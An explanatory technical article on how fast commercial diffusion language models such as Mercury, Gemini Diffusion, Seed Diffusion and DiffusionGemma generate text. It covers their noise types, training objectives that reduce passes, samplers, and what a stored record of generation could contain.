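# Commercial fast diffusion language models: what Mercury, Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion disclose about how they generate text

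## The three systems and how diffusion models write text

A diffusion language model is a neural network that generates text by starting from noise or placeholders and refining many positions at once over repeated passes. Most language models instead write one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Diffusion became the standard way to generate images well before it worked for text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when small text diffusion models began to match conventional ones in quality.

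Three developers have since shown the public fast models of this kind. The start-up Inception sells the Mercury series, Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, and ByteDance's research group Seed followed with Seed Diffusion Preview that July. All three report speeds near or above 1,000 tokens per second. Google has also released DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemini Diffusion whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. Its documentation is much fuller than that of the closed models, so much of what outsiders know about how fast text diffusion works comes from it.

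Commercial diffusion models are sold on their speed, but their method also changes what anyone can find out later about how an answer was written. The finished text doesn't show which parts the model wrote first, as it does with a conventional model, which writes from left to right.

### One token at a time, or many

A conventional model is autoregressive: it computes probabilities for the next token from all the tokens before it, picks one, appends it and starts again. One run of the network is a pass, so a text of *n* tokens takes *n* passes. The probability of the whole text is a product with one factor per token:

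p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Serving software can shorten the process by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to verify, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) puts at 3 to 6 tokens per pass. The order is still left to right, and a token never changes once the model has emitted it. Kuleshov and colleagues count this as a weakness, since an early mistake stays in the text and affects everything after it. It also makes the process easy to reconstruct, because the text after five tokens was just the first five tokens of the final answer, and anyone who has that answer has every intermediate version too.

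In each pass, a diffusion model processes a whole stretch of text, including any tokens already to the right of a given position. It returns a probability for each vocabulary token at every position. A separate procedure, the sampler, then decides which positions receive a token, which change and which stay open, and the program feeds the result back into the network for the next pass. The computation needed for an answer therefore depends mainly on the number of passes, or step count, and much less directly on the number of tokens. DiffusionGemma fills 256 positions in about 12 passes on average, or roughly 20 tokens per pass.

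### What counts as noise

An image diffusion model can add a little noise to every pixel. Tokens are discrete, so a text model can't change one slightly, and developers mainly use two substitutes for this noise.

In masked diffusion, the noise is a placeholder called a mask. During training, a program masks each token of a real text with a probability that it redraws each time, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens. Generation starts with every token masked. In uniform-state diffusion, the program instead replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and generation starts with random tokens. DiffusionGemma works this way, starting from 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

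The choice affects whether a model can revise, meaning replace a token it has already filled in. Plain masked diffusion can't, because its training examples contain only masks and correct tokens, so the network isn't trained to replace a wrong one. According to ByteDance's *Seed Diffusion* (2025), a model trained this way treats every visible token as correct and cannot repair its own errors. Developers work around this by letting the sampler put masks back over some tokens, or by training the network to overwrite them directly. Random-token noise needs neither fix, because the model may replace the token at any position at every step. Kuleshov and colleagues write that masked models usually train faster and predict text better, while random-token models correct errors more readily and so tolerate faster sampling.

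Of the three commercial developers, only ByteDance has described its noise in detail. Seed Diffusion trains mostly on masks, with small edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) added later in training, and generates from a sequence of masks. For Mercury, Inception's chief executive Ermon refers only to "pure noise" in *Introducing Mercury, the World’s First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Diffusion*, says that the model learns "by refining noise, step-by-step". Neither phrase shows whether the starting text consists of masks, random tokens or something else. Random tokens are a reasonable guess for Gemini Diffusion, given its descendant, but only a guess. Kuleshov also co-wrote Inception's technical report on Mercury, yet the table of design choices in his tutorial covers three open-weight families but not Mercury.

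### Eight tokens in three passes

Suppose someone asks about a local bakery and the answer takes eight tokens: seven words and a full stop. The noise consists of masks, shown as □. The sampler can overwrite a token it has already placed.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Snapshot after pass 1 | The | □ | □ | □ | shop | □ | □ | . |
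| Snapshot after pass 2 | The | bakers | opens | the | shop | □ | □ | . |
| Snapshot after pass 3 | The | bakers | open | the | shop | at | six | . |

The rows together form the trajectory, the full sequence of intermediate texts from starting noise to final answer. Pass 1 fills three positions. Pass 2 fills three more, leaving the ungrammatical phrase *bakers opens*. Pass 3 fills the remaining two and changes *opens* to *open*.

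The slip is typical of the method. Within one pass, the network computes the probabilities for every position from the same snapshot, and the sampler draws each token separately. If *s* is the snapshot going into the pass, the probability of the new tokens is p(x₂ | *s*) · p(x₃ | *s*) · p(x₄ | *s*), with no factor that links one new token to another. Suppose that after pass 1 the network rates *baker opens* and *bakers open* as equally likely. Position 2 then gets *baker* or *bakers* with probability one half each, position 3 gets *opens* or *open* likewise, and half of all draws produce a mismatch. An autoregressive model with the same probabilities would never produce one, because it chooses the verb after the noun. Both the Cornell tutorial and the DiffusionGemma report acknowledge this limitation. Samplers reduce mismatches by accepting mainly high-confidence tokens, and a later pass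 can repair those that remain because its input includes both words.

Commitment is the point after which a token no longer changes. Here positions 1, 5 and 8 commit in pass 1, positions 2 and 4 in pass 2, and positions 3, 6 and 7 in pass 3. The second snapshot doesn't show that *bakers* will stay and *opens* will change, so when a model can revise its tokens, committed ones can be identified only from later passes. Google's descriptions differ on when tokens commit. The launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), describes the model as "locking in correct tokens" on each pass. According to the technical report, which is more exact, a token that the sampler accepted in an earlier pass can still be revised until the whole stretch is finished.

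Pass 2 added *bakers*, *opens* and *the*, and the snapshots don't show which came first. In one sense none did, because a single run of the network produced all three sets of probabilities and none of the three draws depended on the others. But the sampler may still accept the words in some order. DiffusionGemma's sampler, for example, ranks positions by how certain the prediction is and accepts them from the top down. In such a system, *the* could have ranked first and *opens* last, just above the cut-off, but the snapshot would look the same under any ranking of the three. The order can't be recovered unless the software stores the ranking during the pass.

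The passes happen in order, but the final text doesn't preserve that order either. If eight positions are filled in exactly three passes, with at least one position filled in each pass and no revisions, the same sentence can be produced in 3⁸ − 3 · 2⁸ + 3 = 5,796 different ways, compared with only one when writing a token at a time from left to right.

Random-token noise would make the snapshots harder to read. The first might read *The lamp seven of shop grey under.* A mask shows that a position is still open, but *lamp* and *shop* are both ordinary words, so an observer with only this snapshot cannot tell which of them the model chose. Comparing two successive snapshots helps, because DiffusionGemma's sampler draws fresh random tokens for every position it has not accepted. A word that survives from one pass to the next is therefore very probably the model's choice.

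### Blocks

Answers vary in length, but basic masked diffusion needs a fixed number of positions from the start. The usual solution is to generate text in blocks. The model refines all the positions in one block together, then finishes that block and moves on to the next. DiffusionGemma's block, which Google calls a canvas, is 256 tokens long. Once a canvas is finished, its tokens can't change, and the model uses them as context for the next canvas. Seed Diffusion also generates its blocks in order, and Google DeepMind describes Gemini Diffusion as generating "entire blocks of tokens at once".

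DiffusionGemma therefore writes left to right from one canvas to the next. In a 600-token text, token 300 must have been written after token 200 because they belong to different canvases. Tokens 200 and 201 share a canvas, so we can't tell from the final text which was written first.

### Releases and access

| Release | Developer | Date | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder | Inception | February 2025; technical report 17 June 2025 | Web playground; API and on-premise installation for business customers |
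| Gemini Diffusion | Google DeepMind | 20 May 2025 | Experimental demo with a waitlist |
| Seed Diffusion Preview | ByteDance Seed | 31 July 2025 | Web demo |
| Mercury 2 | Inception | 24 February 2026 | API and web chat |
| DiffusionGemma | Google DeepMind | 10 June 2026 | Downloadable weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mercury 2.5 | Inception | 8 September 2026 | API, also through partners |
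| Mercury 3 | Inception | About 20 October 2026 | API, also through partners |

Mercury is the only one of the three commercial systems that has become a continuing product available through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. The technical report *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) covers the coding models, which came in two sizes, Mini and Small. Inception then announced in *Introducing Mercury, our General Chat Diffusion Large Language Model* that a general chat model had left closed beta. Mercury 2 added reasoning, meaning that the model works through a problem before it answers. According to Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2*, it also accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so customers can swap it in for a conventional model without rewriting their software. The hosting company Baseten's page *Mercury 2.5*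 gives the next version a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) of 260,000 tokens, up from 128,000.

Less is public about Mercury 3, and it comes from press reports that relay Inception's claims. *Inception представила Mercury 3*, from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, lists a context window of one million tokens and access through Inception's own API, Baseten, OpenRouter and Vercel. It describes the model as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1 but gives no parameter count for either. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* notes that the performance results come from the company itself.

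Gemini Diffusion never reached that stage. Google opened the demo to people on a waitlist (*Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model*, 2025). Simon Willison, a developer and blogger who tried the preview, recalls in *DiffusionGemma* (2026) that Google "briefly released" the model and then made no further announcements about it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's product page still listed the demo as "currently available". This is weak evidence that the demo still runs, because the page may simply not have been updated.

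The status of ByteDance's demo is just as uncertain. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Diffusion Preview Released* (2025) links to the demo and the paper but offers neither an API nor weights. The model is narrower than the others, since ByteDance trained it only on code and related data and deliberately left out long written reasoning.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run DiffusionGemma, inspect it and alter its sampler, which is not true of the three commercial systems. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say that it builds on Gemini Diffusion research, but it is not a public copy of Gemini Diffusion. Its developers started from the finished weights of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and retrained them for diffusion. Measurements of DiffusionGemma directly establish only how that model behaves. They are a good hint about Gemini Diffusion, but for Mercury and Seed Diffusion they show only what a fast system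 of this type can be like.

### What a full record would hold

A behavioural record is everything someone has stored about a generation that they could later use to examine how it proceeded. A complete record would contain eight items.

| Item | Content | In the bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The answer as the user receives it | *The bakers open the shop at six.* |
| Snapshots | The text as it stood after each pass | The last three rows of the example |
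| Commitment times | The pass in which each position took its final token | Pass 3 for *open*, pass 1 for *shop* |
| Model confidence | The probabilities at each position in each pass | One half for *opens* in pass 2 |
| Rejected candidates | Likely tokens that the sampler passed over or later replaced | *opens*; perhaps *seven* at position 7 |
| Reasoning text | Any working that the model writes out before its answer | None |
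| Sampler settings and random seed | The rules for accepting tokens, the limit on passes, and the number from which the program derives its random draws | Three passes, overwriting allowed |
| Model version | The exact weights and software | Whichever release produced the answer |

A complete set of snapshots shows the commitment times and the rejected candidates that appeared in the text, such as *opens*, but not *seven*, which lost to *six* within a single pass and never appeared. Autoregressive generation also loses confidence and candidates that never appeared, unless the software saves them. With diffusion, an observer can also lose the snapshots and commitment times, which can be worked out from the finished text when generation is autoregressive.

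Reasoning text and snapshots are easy to confuse. Reasoning text is output that the model writes as a separate passage before the answer, and DiffusionGemma generates that passage through noise, passes and revisions like any other. A snapshot is an unfinished draft of a passage, whether reasoning or answer. A provider could therefore release the complete reasoning text without revealing anything about how the model generated it.

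Snapshots of the canvas also miss part of the state of the process, because DiffusionGemma carries a set of numbers, computed from its latest predictions, from each pass into the next. Replay, which means running the same request again so that it reproduces the same trajectory, would regenerate those numbers too. It depends on the last two items in the table. A replay of DiffusionGemma has to match all three random parts of its sampling: the starting canvas, the draw of each token, and the fresh noise for positions that the sampler has not accepted.

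It also has to use the same model, and a product name may not be enough to identify one. Inception's *The Next Step for dLLMs* announced a larger model that kept the name Mercury, so a log that contains only "Mercury" could refer to the larger model or the earlier one.

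## How the models are trained to finish in few passes

Denoising training alone doesn't make a model fast. It teaches the network to guess a clean text from a noisy one, and the developer can then run it for any number of passes. But with fewer passes, the model has to produce more tokens in each one, and it can't choose a token based on the others it draws in the same pass. ByteDance's *Seed Diffusion* states that cutting the number of steps can severely degrade the output, and Google ran into the same problem with DiffusionGemma halfway through its training.

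A model can generate text in fewer passes if its predictions are more certain. In the bakery example, half of all draws produced a mismatch because the network rated *baker opens* and *bakers open* as equally likely. Suppose further training shifts the probabilities to 95% for *baker opens* and 5% for *bakers open*. The sampler still draws the two words separately, but a mismatch now occurs in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of draws. The output also becomes less varied, because *bakers open* was an equally good phrase and now almost never appears. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

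ByteDance and Google both describe a training stage that shortens generation. Inception's technical report on Mercury describes none.

### The Mercury objective

Khanna and colleagues define the Mercury models by a pair of processes. The noising process *q* starts from a clean text *x* and makes it noisier over *T* time steps, which gives a series of texts z₁, z₂ and so on. Each depends only on the one before it, hence the notation q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁). By step *T* the text follows a known noise distribution, so generation can start from a random draw. The denoising process runs the other way. It uses a network with weights θ, and training looks for the weights that minimise

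L(x) = −E [ γ(t) · log pθ(x | zₜ) ]

pθ(x | zₜ) is the probability that the network assigns to the original text given the noisy version. The closer this is to 1, the lower the loss. E is the average over time steps and over the noisy versions that *q* can produce. The weight γ(t), which is never negative, sets how much each noise level counts.

To generate text, the program has to get from zₜ to the slightly cleaner zₜ₋₁. Khanna and colleagues give this as one way to do it:

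pθ(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ) = Σₓ q(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, x) · pθ(x | zₜ)

The sum covers too many possible clean texts to list, but a program can still sample from the distribution it defines. The program draws one guess at the clean text from the network, then draws zₜ₋₁ from *q* as a text partway between zₜ and that guess. If the noise consists of masks and decreases evenly, each remaining mask is filled with probability 1/t. With T = 4, the program fills on average a quarter of the masks in its first pass, then a third of the rest, then half, then all that remain, so the eight-token bakery sentence gains about two tokens per pass. With T = 2, the same network would fill about four per pass.

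The loss scores one guess from one noisy text and has no term for the number of passes, so it does not favour a network that can finish in fewer passes.

The formula is also too general to reveal the type of noise. If *q* inserts masks, it becomes the kind of loss that ByteDance uses, and if *q* inserts random tokens and γ(t) is 1, it comes very close to Google's. Khanna and colleagues do place the noisy texts in the same set of token sequences as the clean ones, which rules out methods that add numerical noise to the vectors representing words. This is also weak evidence for random tokens over masks, since a mask isn't strictly a natural-language token, but researchers often treat it as one more vocabulary entry.

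Mercury's methods extend score entropy discrete diffusion (SEDD), which Aaron Lou, Chenlin Meng and Inception's Stefano Ermon introduced in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023). Khanna and colleagues cite this paper as reference 28. A SEDD network takes a noisy text *z* and estimates how much more or less probable a variant *y* would be, as the ratio p(y)/p(z), rather than predicting the clean text directly. Ratios are easier to learn than probabilities because the probability of a whole text depends on a total over all possible texts, which cancels out in a ratio. SEDD also needs only the ratios between texts that are close to each other, as *Diffusion of Thoughts* (2024) explains. These ratios, together called the concrete score, are what a program needs to run the noising process backwards, according to *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy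 Discrete Diffusion* (2026).

For a true ratio *r* and an estimate *s*, SEDD's loss is s − r · log s, plus a term that doesn't depend on *s*. The loss has slope 1 − r/s, which is zero when *s* equals *r*, so it is lowest when the estimate is right.

Mercury's printed loss looks quite different, since it rewards predicting the clean text. The two approaches are still compatible because a prediction of the clean text also yields the ratios:

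p(y) / p(z) = E [ q(y | x) / q(z | x) ]

The average covers the clean texts *x* that could have produced *z*, each weighted by its probability. The developer chose *q* and can compute both of its terms, so the network only needs to predict *x* well. Inception may therefore have replaced the SEDD loss with direct prediction, or it may have printed the simpler formula as an illustration. The only extension Khanna and colleagues describe is "careful modifications to the data and computation" to train at a larger scale.

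The citation doesn't show which type of noise is used either. SEDD adds noise according to a table of rates at which each token turns into others, and a developer can set those rates so that tokens turn into masks or into random tokens.

The June 2025 report does not disclose the type of noise, the weighting γ(t) (described only as "user-specified"), the number of time steps, or any distillation or other training to reduce the number of passes. It does say that Inception trained the models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using on the order of trillions of tokens from web crawls and from proprietary real and synthetic datasets. Khanna and colleagues add that Mercury models "can benefit" from the usual methods of training on human preferences, with a denoising loss replacing the autoregressive one, but do not say whether the released models had such training.

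The Mercury paper mentions reducing passes only when discussing earlier work. According to the paper, models such as SEDD showed that networks with under a billion parameters could use fewer passes, but these models didn't run faster in practice. The paper attributes Mercury's speed to better use of the hardware and to a proprietary engine that balances speed against quality.

### Seed Diffusion: masks, edits and selected orders

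ByteDance has published a formula for every stage of Seed Diffusion's training. For the first 80% of the diffusion training steps, a program masks tokens independently of one another. At noise level *t*, each token becomes a mask with probability m(t) and stays as it is with probability 1 − m(t), where m(t) rises with *t*. (The paper writes this probability as γ, the letter that Inception uses for its weight.)

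For the last 20%, ByteDance keeps the masks and adds a second kind of corruption. The program takes a clean text of *n* tokens and applies *k* random edits, which can be insertions, deletions or substitutions:

k = α(t) · n, rounded down, with α(t) between 0 and 0.1

A 200-token function therefore gets at most 20 edits. The aim is to control the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token edits that turns one text into another. This works only approximately, because a deletion can undo an earlier insertion. Insertions and deletions also shift every later token, and the paper doesn't explain how the loss lines up texts of different lengths.

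With eₜ for the edited text and zₜ for the masked one, the loss is

L = −E [ log pθ(x | eₜ) ] − E [ (m′(t) / m(t)) · Σᵢ log pθ(xᵢ | zₜ) ]

The sum covers only the masked positions, and m′(t) is the rate at which the masking probability rises. If that probability rises evenly from 0 to 1, the weight m′(t)/m(t) is 1/t. A masked token counts ten times as much in a text with a tenth of its tokens masked as in a fully masked text. Since the lightly masked text also has a tenth as many masks, each noise level contributes about equally. The term with eₜ replaces a term that, in the standard formula, only trains the network to reproduce a clean text from itself. Edited tokens aren't marked, so the network has to check every token, including the correct ones.

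ByteDance introduced the edits to prevent overconfidence and repetition. They help speed only indirectly, since a model can fill more positions at once if it can correct mistakes later. They also allow a wrong word to appear in one intermediate text and be gone from the next.

The evidence that the edits help is thin. In its announcement, ByteDance Seed credits them with a gain of 4.8 percentage points on CanItEdit, a benchmark of code-editing tasks, but the scores it gives, 54.3 and 50.5, differ by 3.8. More importantly, the 50.5 belongs to ByteDance's own autoregressive model, Seed-Coder-8B, rather than to Seed Diffusion without edit training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of edit training. The paper doesn't compare versions of the same model with and without a given training stage (an ablation). On Aider, another code-editing benchmark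 in the paper, Seed Diffusion scores 44.4 and Seed-Coder-8B scores 57.1.

The next stage deals with the order in which the model fills positions. Training on random masks is equivalent to training on every possible order, and eight tokens can already come one at a time in 8! = 40,320 orders. ByteDance's researchers argue that many of these are redundant or harmful. They have the model generate a large pool of trajectories for each sample and keep those with the highest evidence lower bound, a computable minimum for the log-probability that the model gives the text. They then fine-tune on the selected trajectories:

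L = −E [ λ(z) · log pθ(x | f(z)) ]

Here *z* is a snapshot from a selected trajectory and *x* is the clean text it leads to. The weight λ balances the noise levels, and *f* adds further corruption similar to the edits. The size of the pool and the share of trajectories selected from it are not public.

ByteDance Seed justifies this stage by pointing to dependencies in code, such as the rule that a program must declare a variable before using it. The filter keeps the orders that score best under the model's own probabilities without testing for such rules, so these orders may or may not match what a programmer would consider sensible. The stage probably helps speed because the network trains more on the kinds of partial text that occur during generation, and so makes more confident predictions from them.

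This fine-tuning is the Seed Diffusion training stage that most clearly changes which intermediate texts appear, because it makes some generation orders more common and others rarer. If a variable's declaration appears in a snapshot before its use does, that order may come from the fine-tuning and not reflect the particular request.

### Rewarding shorter trajectories

Only Seed Diffusion's final stage targets the number of passes directly. It is on-policy, which means that the model trains on trajectories that it has just generated itself. The training minimises

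E [ |τ| − V(x) ]

where |τ| is the number of steps in trajectory τ, *x* is the final text, and *V* is the score that a separate verifier model gives that text. Without *V*, the model could do best by stopping at once with nonsense.

The printed formula weights both terms equally, so the balance between speed and quality depends on the scale of *V*, which the paper doesn't give. If *V* ran from 0 to 1, saving one step would offset the drop from a perfect program to a worthless one. ByteDance presumably used a larger scale or some other safeguard.

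Minimising the number of steps directly made training unstable. ByteDance's researchers switched to a substitute based on the edit distance between snapshots, on the grounds that

|τ| ∝ E [ 1 / d(τᵢ, τⱼ) ]

where *d* is the Levenshtein distance between two snapshots of the same trajectory. If a program fills 240 masks in 12 equal passes, neighbouring snapshots differ by 20 tokens. With 6 passes they differ by 40, so for neighbours the inverse distance halves along with the number of passes. The formula averages over all pairs, however, and there the relationship is looser. In this example, halving the passes lowers the average by only about 27%. The substitute still pushes in the right direction, towards bigger changes between snapshots.

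This makes it the only published objective among these systems that explicitly includes differences between intermediate texts. It rewards large jumps but doesn't reward keeping half-finished text readable, since the verifier scores only the final text. In principle a model could also increase the distances by rewriting the same tokens back and forth, though ByteDance doesn't report this happening. ByteDance compares the effect of the stage to mode filtering, in which a model drops some possible outputs and concentrates on the rest, and its announcement describes the training as implicitly pruning low-quality or inefficient paths. Some routes to an answer that were available earlier in training therefore become rare or disappear.

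How much the stage helps is unclear. ByteDance plots the speed-up during on-policy training, estimated at a fixed block size, but gives no values for the curve in the text or in a table. In its announcement, ByteDance claims that the finished system is 5.4 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar size, but that figure combines the effects of all the training stages, block-wise generation and its in-house serving software.

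### DiffusionGemma's two stages

Google made DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, a model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion took less than 10% as many tokens as training Gemma 4.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on existing text. For each 256-token canvas, a program draws a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and replaces each token with a random one with probability *t*. The network then learns to minimise

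L = −Σᵢ log pθ(xᵢ | zₜ, cₜ, H)

*H* stands for the prompt and the earlier canvases, all free of noise, and cₜ for the numbers the model carries over from its previous predictions. The sum covers all 256 positions, including those that still hold the right token, because nothing marks the random tokens. Google's public fine-tuning software sets cₜ to zero for half the examples, which prepares the network for the first pass of a generation, when there are no previous predictions.

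Before this stage the model couldn't denoise text. After a moderate amount of training it gave good answers without written reasoning, but it took much longer to learn to reason, and its early attempts often collapsed into stuttering or loops. The model also remained slow. Its results kept improving as Google's researchers raised the maximum number of passes per canvas to 192. At that limit, the model generates a 256-token canvas at only about 1.3 tokens per pass, which is close to writing one token at a time in any order. With a rule that stops generation once the text has settled, it averaged about 5 tokens per pass.

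Setting the maximum to 48 ruined the output. On one physics question, the model derived the correct answer, checked it three more times, and then produced closing parentheses until it ran out of room, so the user would have received an empty answer. On a biology question, it reasoned correctly and then repeated the digit 1. Such loops also lower the measured number of passes. A model that repeats one token predicts the next one with very high confidence, which makes the early-stopping rule end the canvas sooner, so a low step count can be a sign of failure.

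Google's second stage, sampler distillation and reinforcement learning, aims to improve quality and speed together. In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the results of a slower or larger teacher, which here is the same model with a slower sampler. The teacher generates answers with a high limit on passes, and a reward measures their quality on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each update to the weights is meant to make well-rewarded answers more likely and to let the model reach them in fewer passes. The improved model then generates the next round of answers.

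This training reduces the number of passes by lowering entropy. In each pass, DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts tokens until their combined entropy reaches a fixed limit, so if the entropy at each position falls to a tenth, it can accept roughly ten times as many tokens. Lower entropy also triggers the early-stopping rule sooner. The teacher uses the same rule, so its trajectories become shorter as training goes on, and the model learns from increasingly short examples. Google's researchers found that continuing this stage made generation faster even after the reward had stopped rising.

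During this stage, tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose by 10 points. Answers became almost half as long, which saves further passes but gives up some of the benefit of longer reasoning. These figures compare the model before and after the whole stage, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of distillation. The report describes the joint objective in words but gives no formula, so outsiders can't repeat the stage exactly, even with the finished weights.

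The conversion also lowered the model's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems. Gemma 4 scores 88.3. DiffusionGemma, with the same weights in both modes, scores 84.2 when it generates one token at a time and 69.1 when it generates by diffusion. Most of the loss on this test therefore comes from generating by diffusion, and less from abilities lost in retraining. Part of the gap between the two modes may be due to answer length, since across seven benchmarks the model writes about 5,200 tokens per answer in autoregressive mode and 4,000 in diffusion mode.

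Lower entropy should also change the intermediate texts, with tokens settling sooner and fewer alternatives appearing on the canvas before the final choice. Nobody outside Google can tell whether a short trajectory follows the teacher's long one but skips most of the intermediate texts, or reaches a similar answer by a different route. The report doesn't specify whether the training rewards resemblance to the teacher's intermediate canvases, and its samples from before and after this stage show only finished text.

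In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that people can largely interpret what the released model passes from one step to the next. They attribute this partly to choices in its design and training. They warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome could make a future model's internal states much harder to read.

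Later fine-tuning can change the number of passes again, even when nobody is trying to. Google's researchers adapted DiffusionGemma to two tasks with ordinary denoising training:

| Task | Passes per canvas, before and after | Result, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 40.65 → 10.72 | 0% → 84.4% of puzzles solved |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical abstracts, with written explanations) | 18.09 → 31.57 | Accuracy 75.6% → 76.6%; BLEU (overlap with reference explanations) 10.76 → 20.67 |

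A Sudoku has one correct solution, so a model that has learned to solve it can predict nearly every cell with high confidence. A medical explanation can take many forms, which is probably why the better explanations needed more passes. A company that fine-tunes DiffusionGemma therefore can't assume that its version will take the same number of passes as Google's, or go through similar intermediate texts.

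### Gemini Diffusion and the undisclosed stages

Google has published far less about how it trained Gemini Diffusion. Its product page describes only how diffusion works in general, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* does not describe the older model's training. The report cites technical papers for Mercury and Seed Diffusion but only the product page for Gemini Diffusion, which suggests that no public paper existed.

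The DiffusionGemma team writes that it developed its method of generating text canvas by canvas in an unpublished manuscript of June 2023, almost two years before Google showed Gemini Diffusion, so Gemini Diffusion may well have used the same method. Its training recipe is harder to infer from DiffusionGemma's, because DiffusionGemma was not trained with diffusion from scratch and it is unknown whether Gemini Diffusion was. DiffusionGemma's developers list the lack of such training among the reasons it scores below Gemma 4.

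Mercury and Gemini Diffusion probably didn't reach their speeds through denoising training alone, since ByteDance needed a further stage for Seed Diffusion and Google needed one for DiffusionGemma. A pass takes DiffusionGemma about 13.6 milliseconds on one H100 GPU, so at the 5 tokens per pass it generated before distillation, it would produce roughly 370 tokens per second. This evidence is indirect, because a smaller network has shorter passes and can reach the same speed with fewer tokens in each, and Inception's report doesn't give the size of either Mercury Coder model.

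## Step counts, block sizes and the choice of which tokens to fix

Training determines how confident a model's predictions are, and the sampler turns those predictions into text. The sampler needs rules for what the first canvas contains, which tokens to keep after a pass, whether kept tokens can change, when to stop and how to move to the next block. These rules determine the number of passes and whether a word in an intermediate text is final, provisional or noise.

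Google has published the whole algorithm for DiffusionGemma. ByteDance explains how Seed Diffusion moves from block to block but not how it chooses tokens within one. Inception's 2025 report mentions an engine for Mercury but doesn't give its rules. The public details of Gemini Diffusion's sampling come mainly from a conference talk.

### DiffusionGemma, pass by pass

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the sampler line by line and gives its default settings. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, recommends these settings for all uses.

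The network first runs once over the prompt. The software stores the network's internal results for each prompt token in a key-value cache, so later passes don't have to recompute them. The software then fills the canvas with 256 random tokens.

In each pass, the network receives the canvas, the cache and a self-conditioning signal computed from its previous predictions. To compute the signal, the software averages the vectors that represent the tokens, weighting them by their predicted probabilities at each position, and puts the result through a small extra network. If the previous pass gave *baker* and *bakers* a probability of one half each at some position, the next pass receives a blend of the two, even if the canvas now holds an unrelated random token there. The signal is zero in the first pass. Engels and colleagues describe the canvas and this signal as an information bottleneck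 between passes.

The network scores every vocabulary token at each of the 256 positions, and the software derives two texts from these scores. The prediction consists of the highest-scoring token at every position. The next canvas has newly drawn tokens at the positions the sampler accepts and random noise everywhere else. When the sampler stops, the prediction becomes the answer. The documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, also describes the output as the most likely tokens. A snapshot could show either text, so anyone storing snapshots has to note which one it is.

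Before drawing tokens, the sampler divides the scores by a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The temperature falls evenly from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the maximum of 48 passes, so less likely tokens have a better chance in early passes. If a canvas finishes in 12 passes, the temperature only falls to about 0.71. Raising the maximum makes the temperature fall more slowly, which changes the probabilities from the second pass onwards, even for a canvas that would have finished early.

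The sampler then calculates the entropy at each position and ranks the positions from most to least certain. It accepts the first *k* positions, where *k* is the largest number for which

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ₋₁ ≤ 0.1

The table shows this rule applied to a canvas of eight positions that will become the bakery sentence. The entropies are invented and use natural logarithms.

| Rank | Position | Likely tokens | Entropy | Sum of entropies ranked above | Result |
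|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *The* | 0.01 | 0 | Accepted |
| 2 | 8 | full stop | 0.01 | 0.01 | Accepted |
| 3 | 4 | *the* | 0.02 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| 4 | 5 | *shop* | 0.03 | 0.04 | Accepted |
| 5 | 2 | *baker*, *bakers* | 0.69 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| 6 | 3 | *opens*, *open* | 0.69 | 0.76 | Noise |
| 7 | 6 | *at*, *before*, *around* | 0.90 | 1.45 | Noise |
| 8 | 7 | *six*, *seven*, *eight* | 1.10 | 2.35 | Noise |

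Position 2 is equally likely to be *baker* or *bakers*, but the sampler accepts it because the four positions ranked above it have a combined entropy of only 0.07. Position 3, the verb, is just as uncertain, but position 2 has raised the sum to 0.76, so the sampler leaves the verb for the next pass. By then the noun is fixed, and the network can use it to predict a verb that agrees, which prevents the mismatch *bakers opens*.

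The sum leaves out the entropy of the last token accepted, so the model may be uncertain about that token. Every pass accepts at least one token, however uncertain it is. Google's developer documentation therefore slightly overstates the rule's effect when it says that the rule selects only tokens the model is relatively certain about.

Drawing tokens separately ignores the information they share, which equals the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest single entropy, so the shared information can't exceed the sum of the other entropies. The sampler ranks positions by entropy, so the largest always belongs to the last position accepted, which is why the sum can omit it. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the limit of 0.1 therefore caps how much dependence between tokens the sampler can ignore in one pass.

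Mismatches can still occur. Suppose the network assigned 99% probability to *baker opens* and 1% to *bakers open*, with no uncertainty about the other tokens. Each of the two positions would have an entropy of about 0.056, so the sampler would accept both, and about 2% of draws would pair a noun and verb that don't agree.

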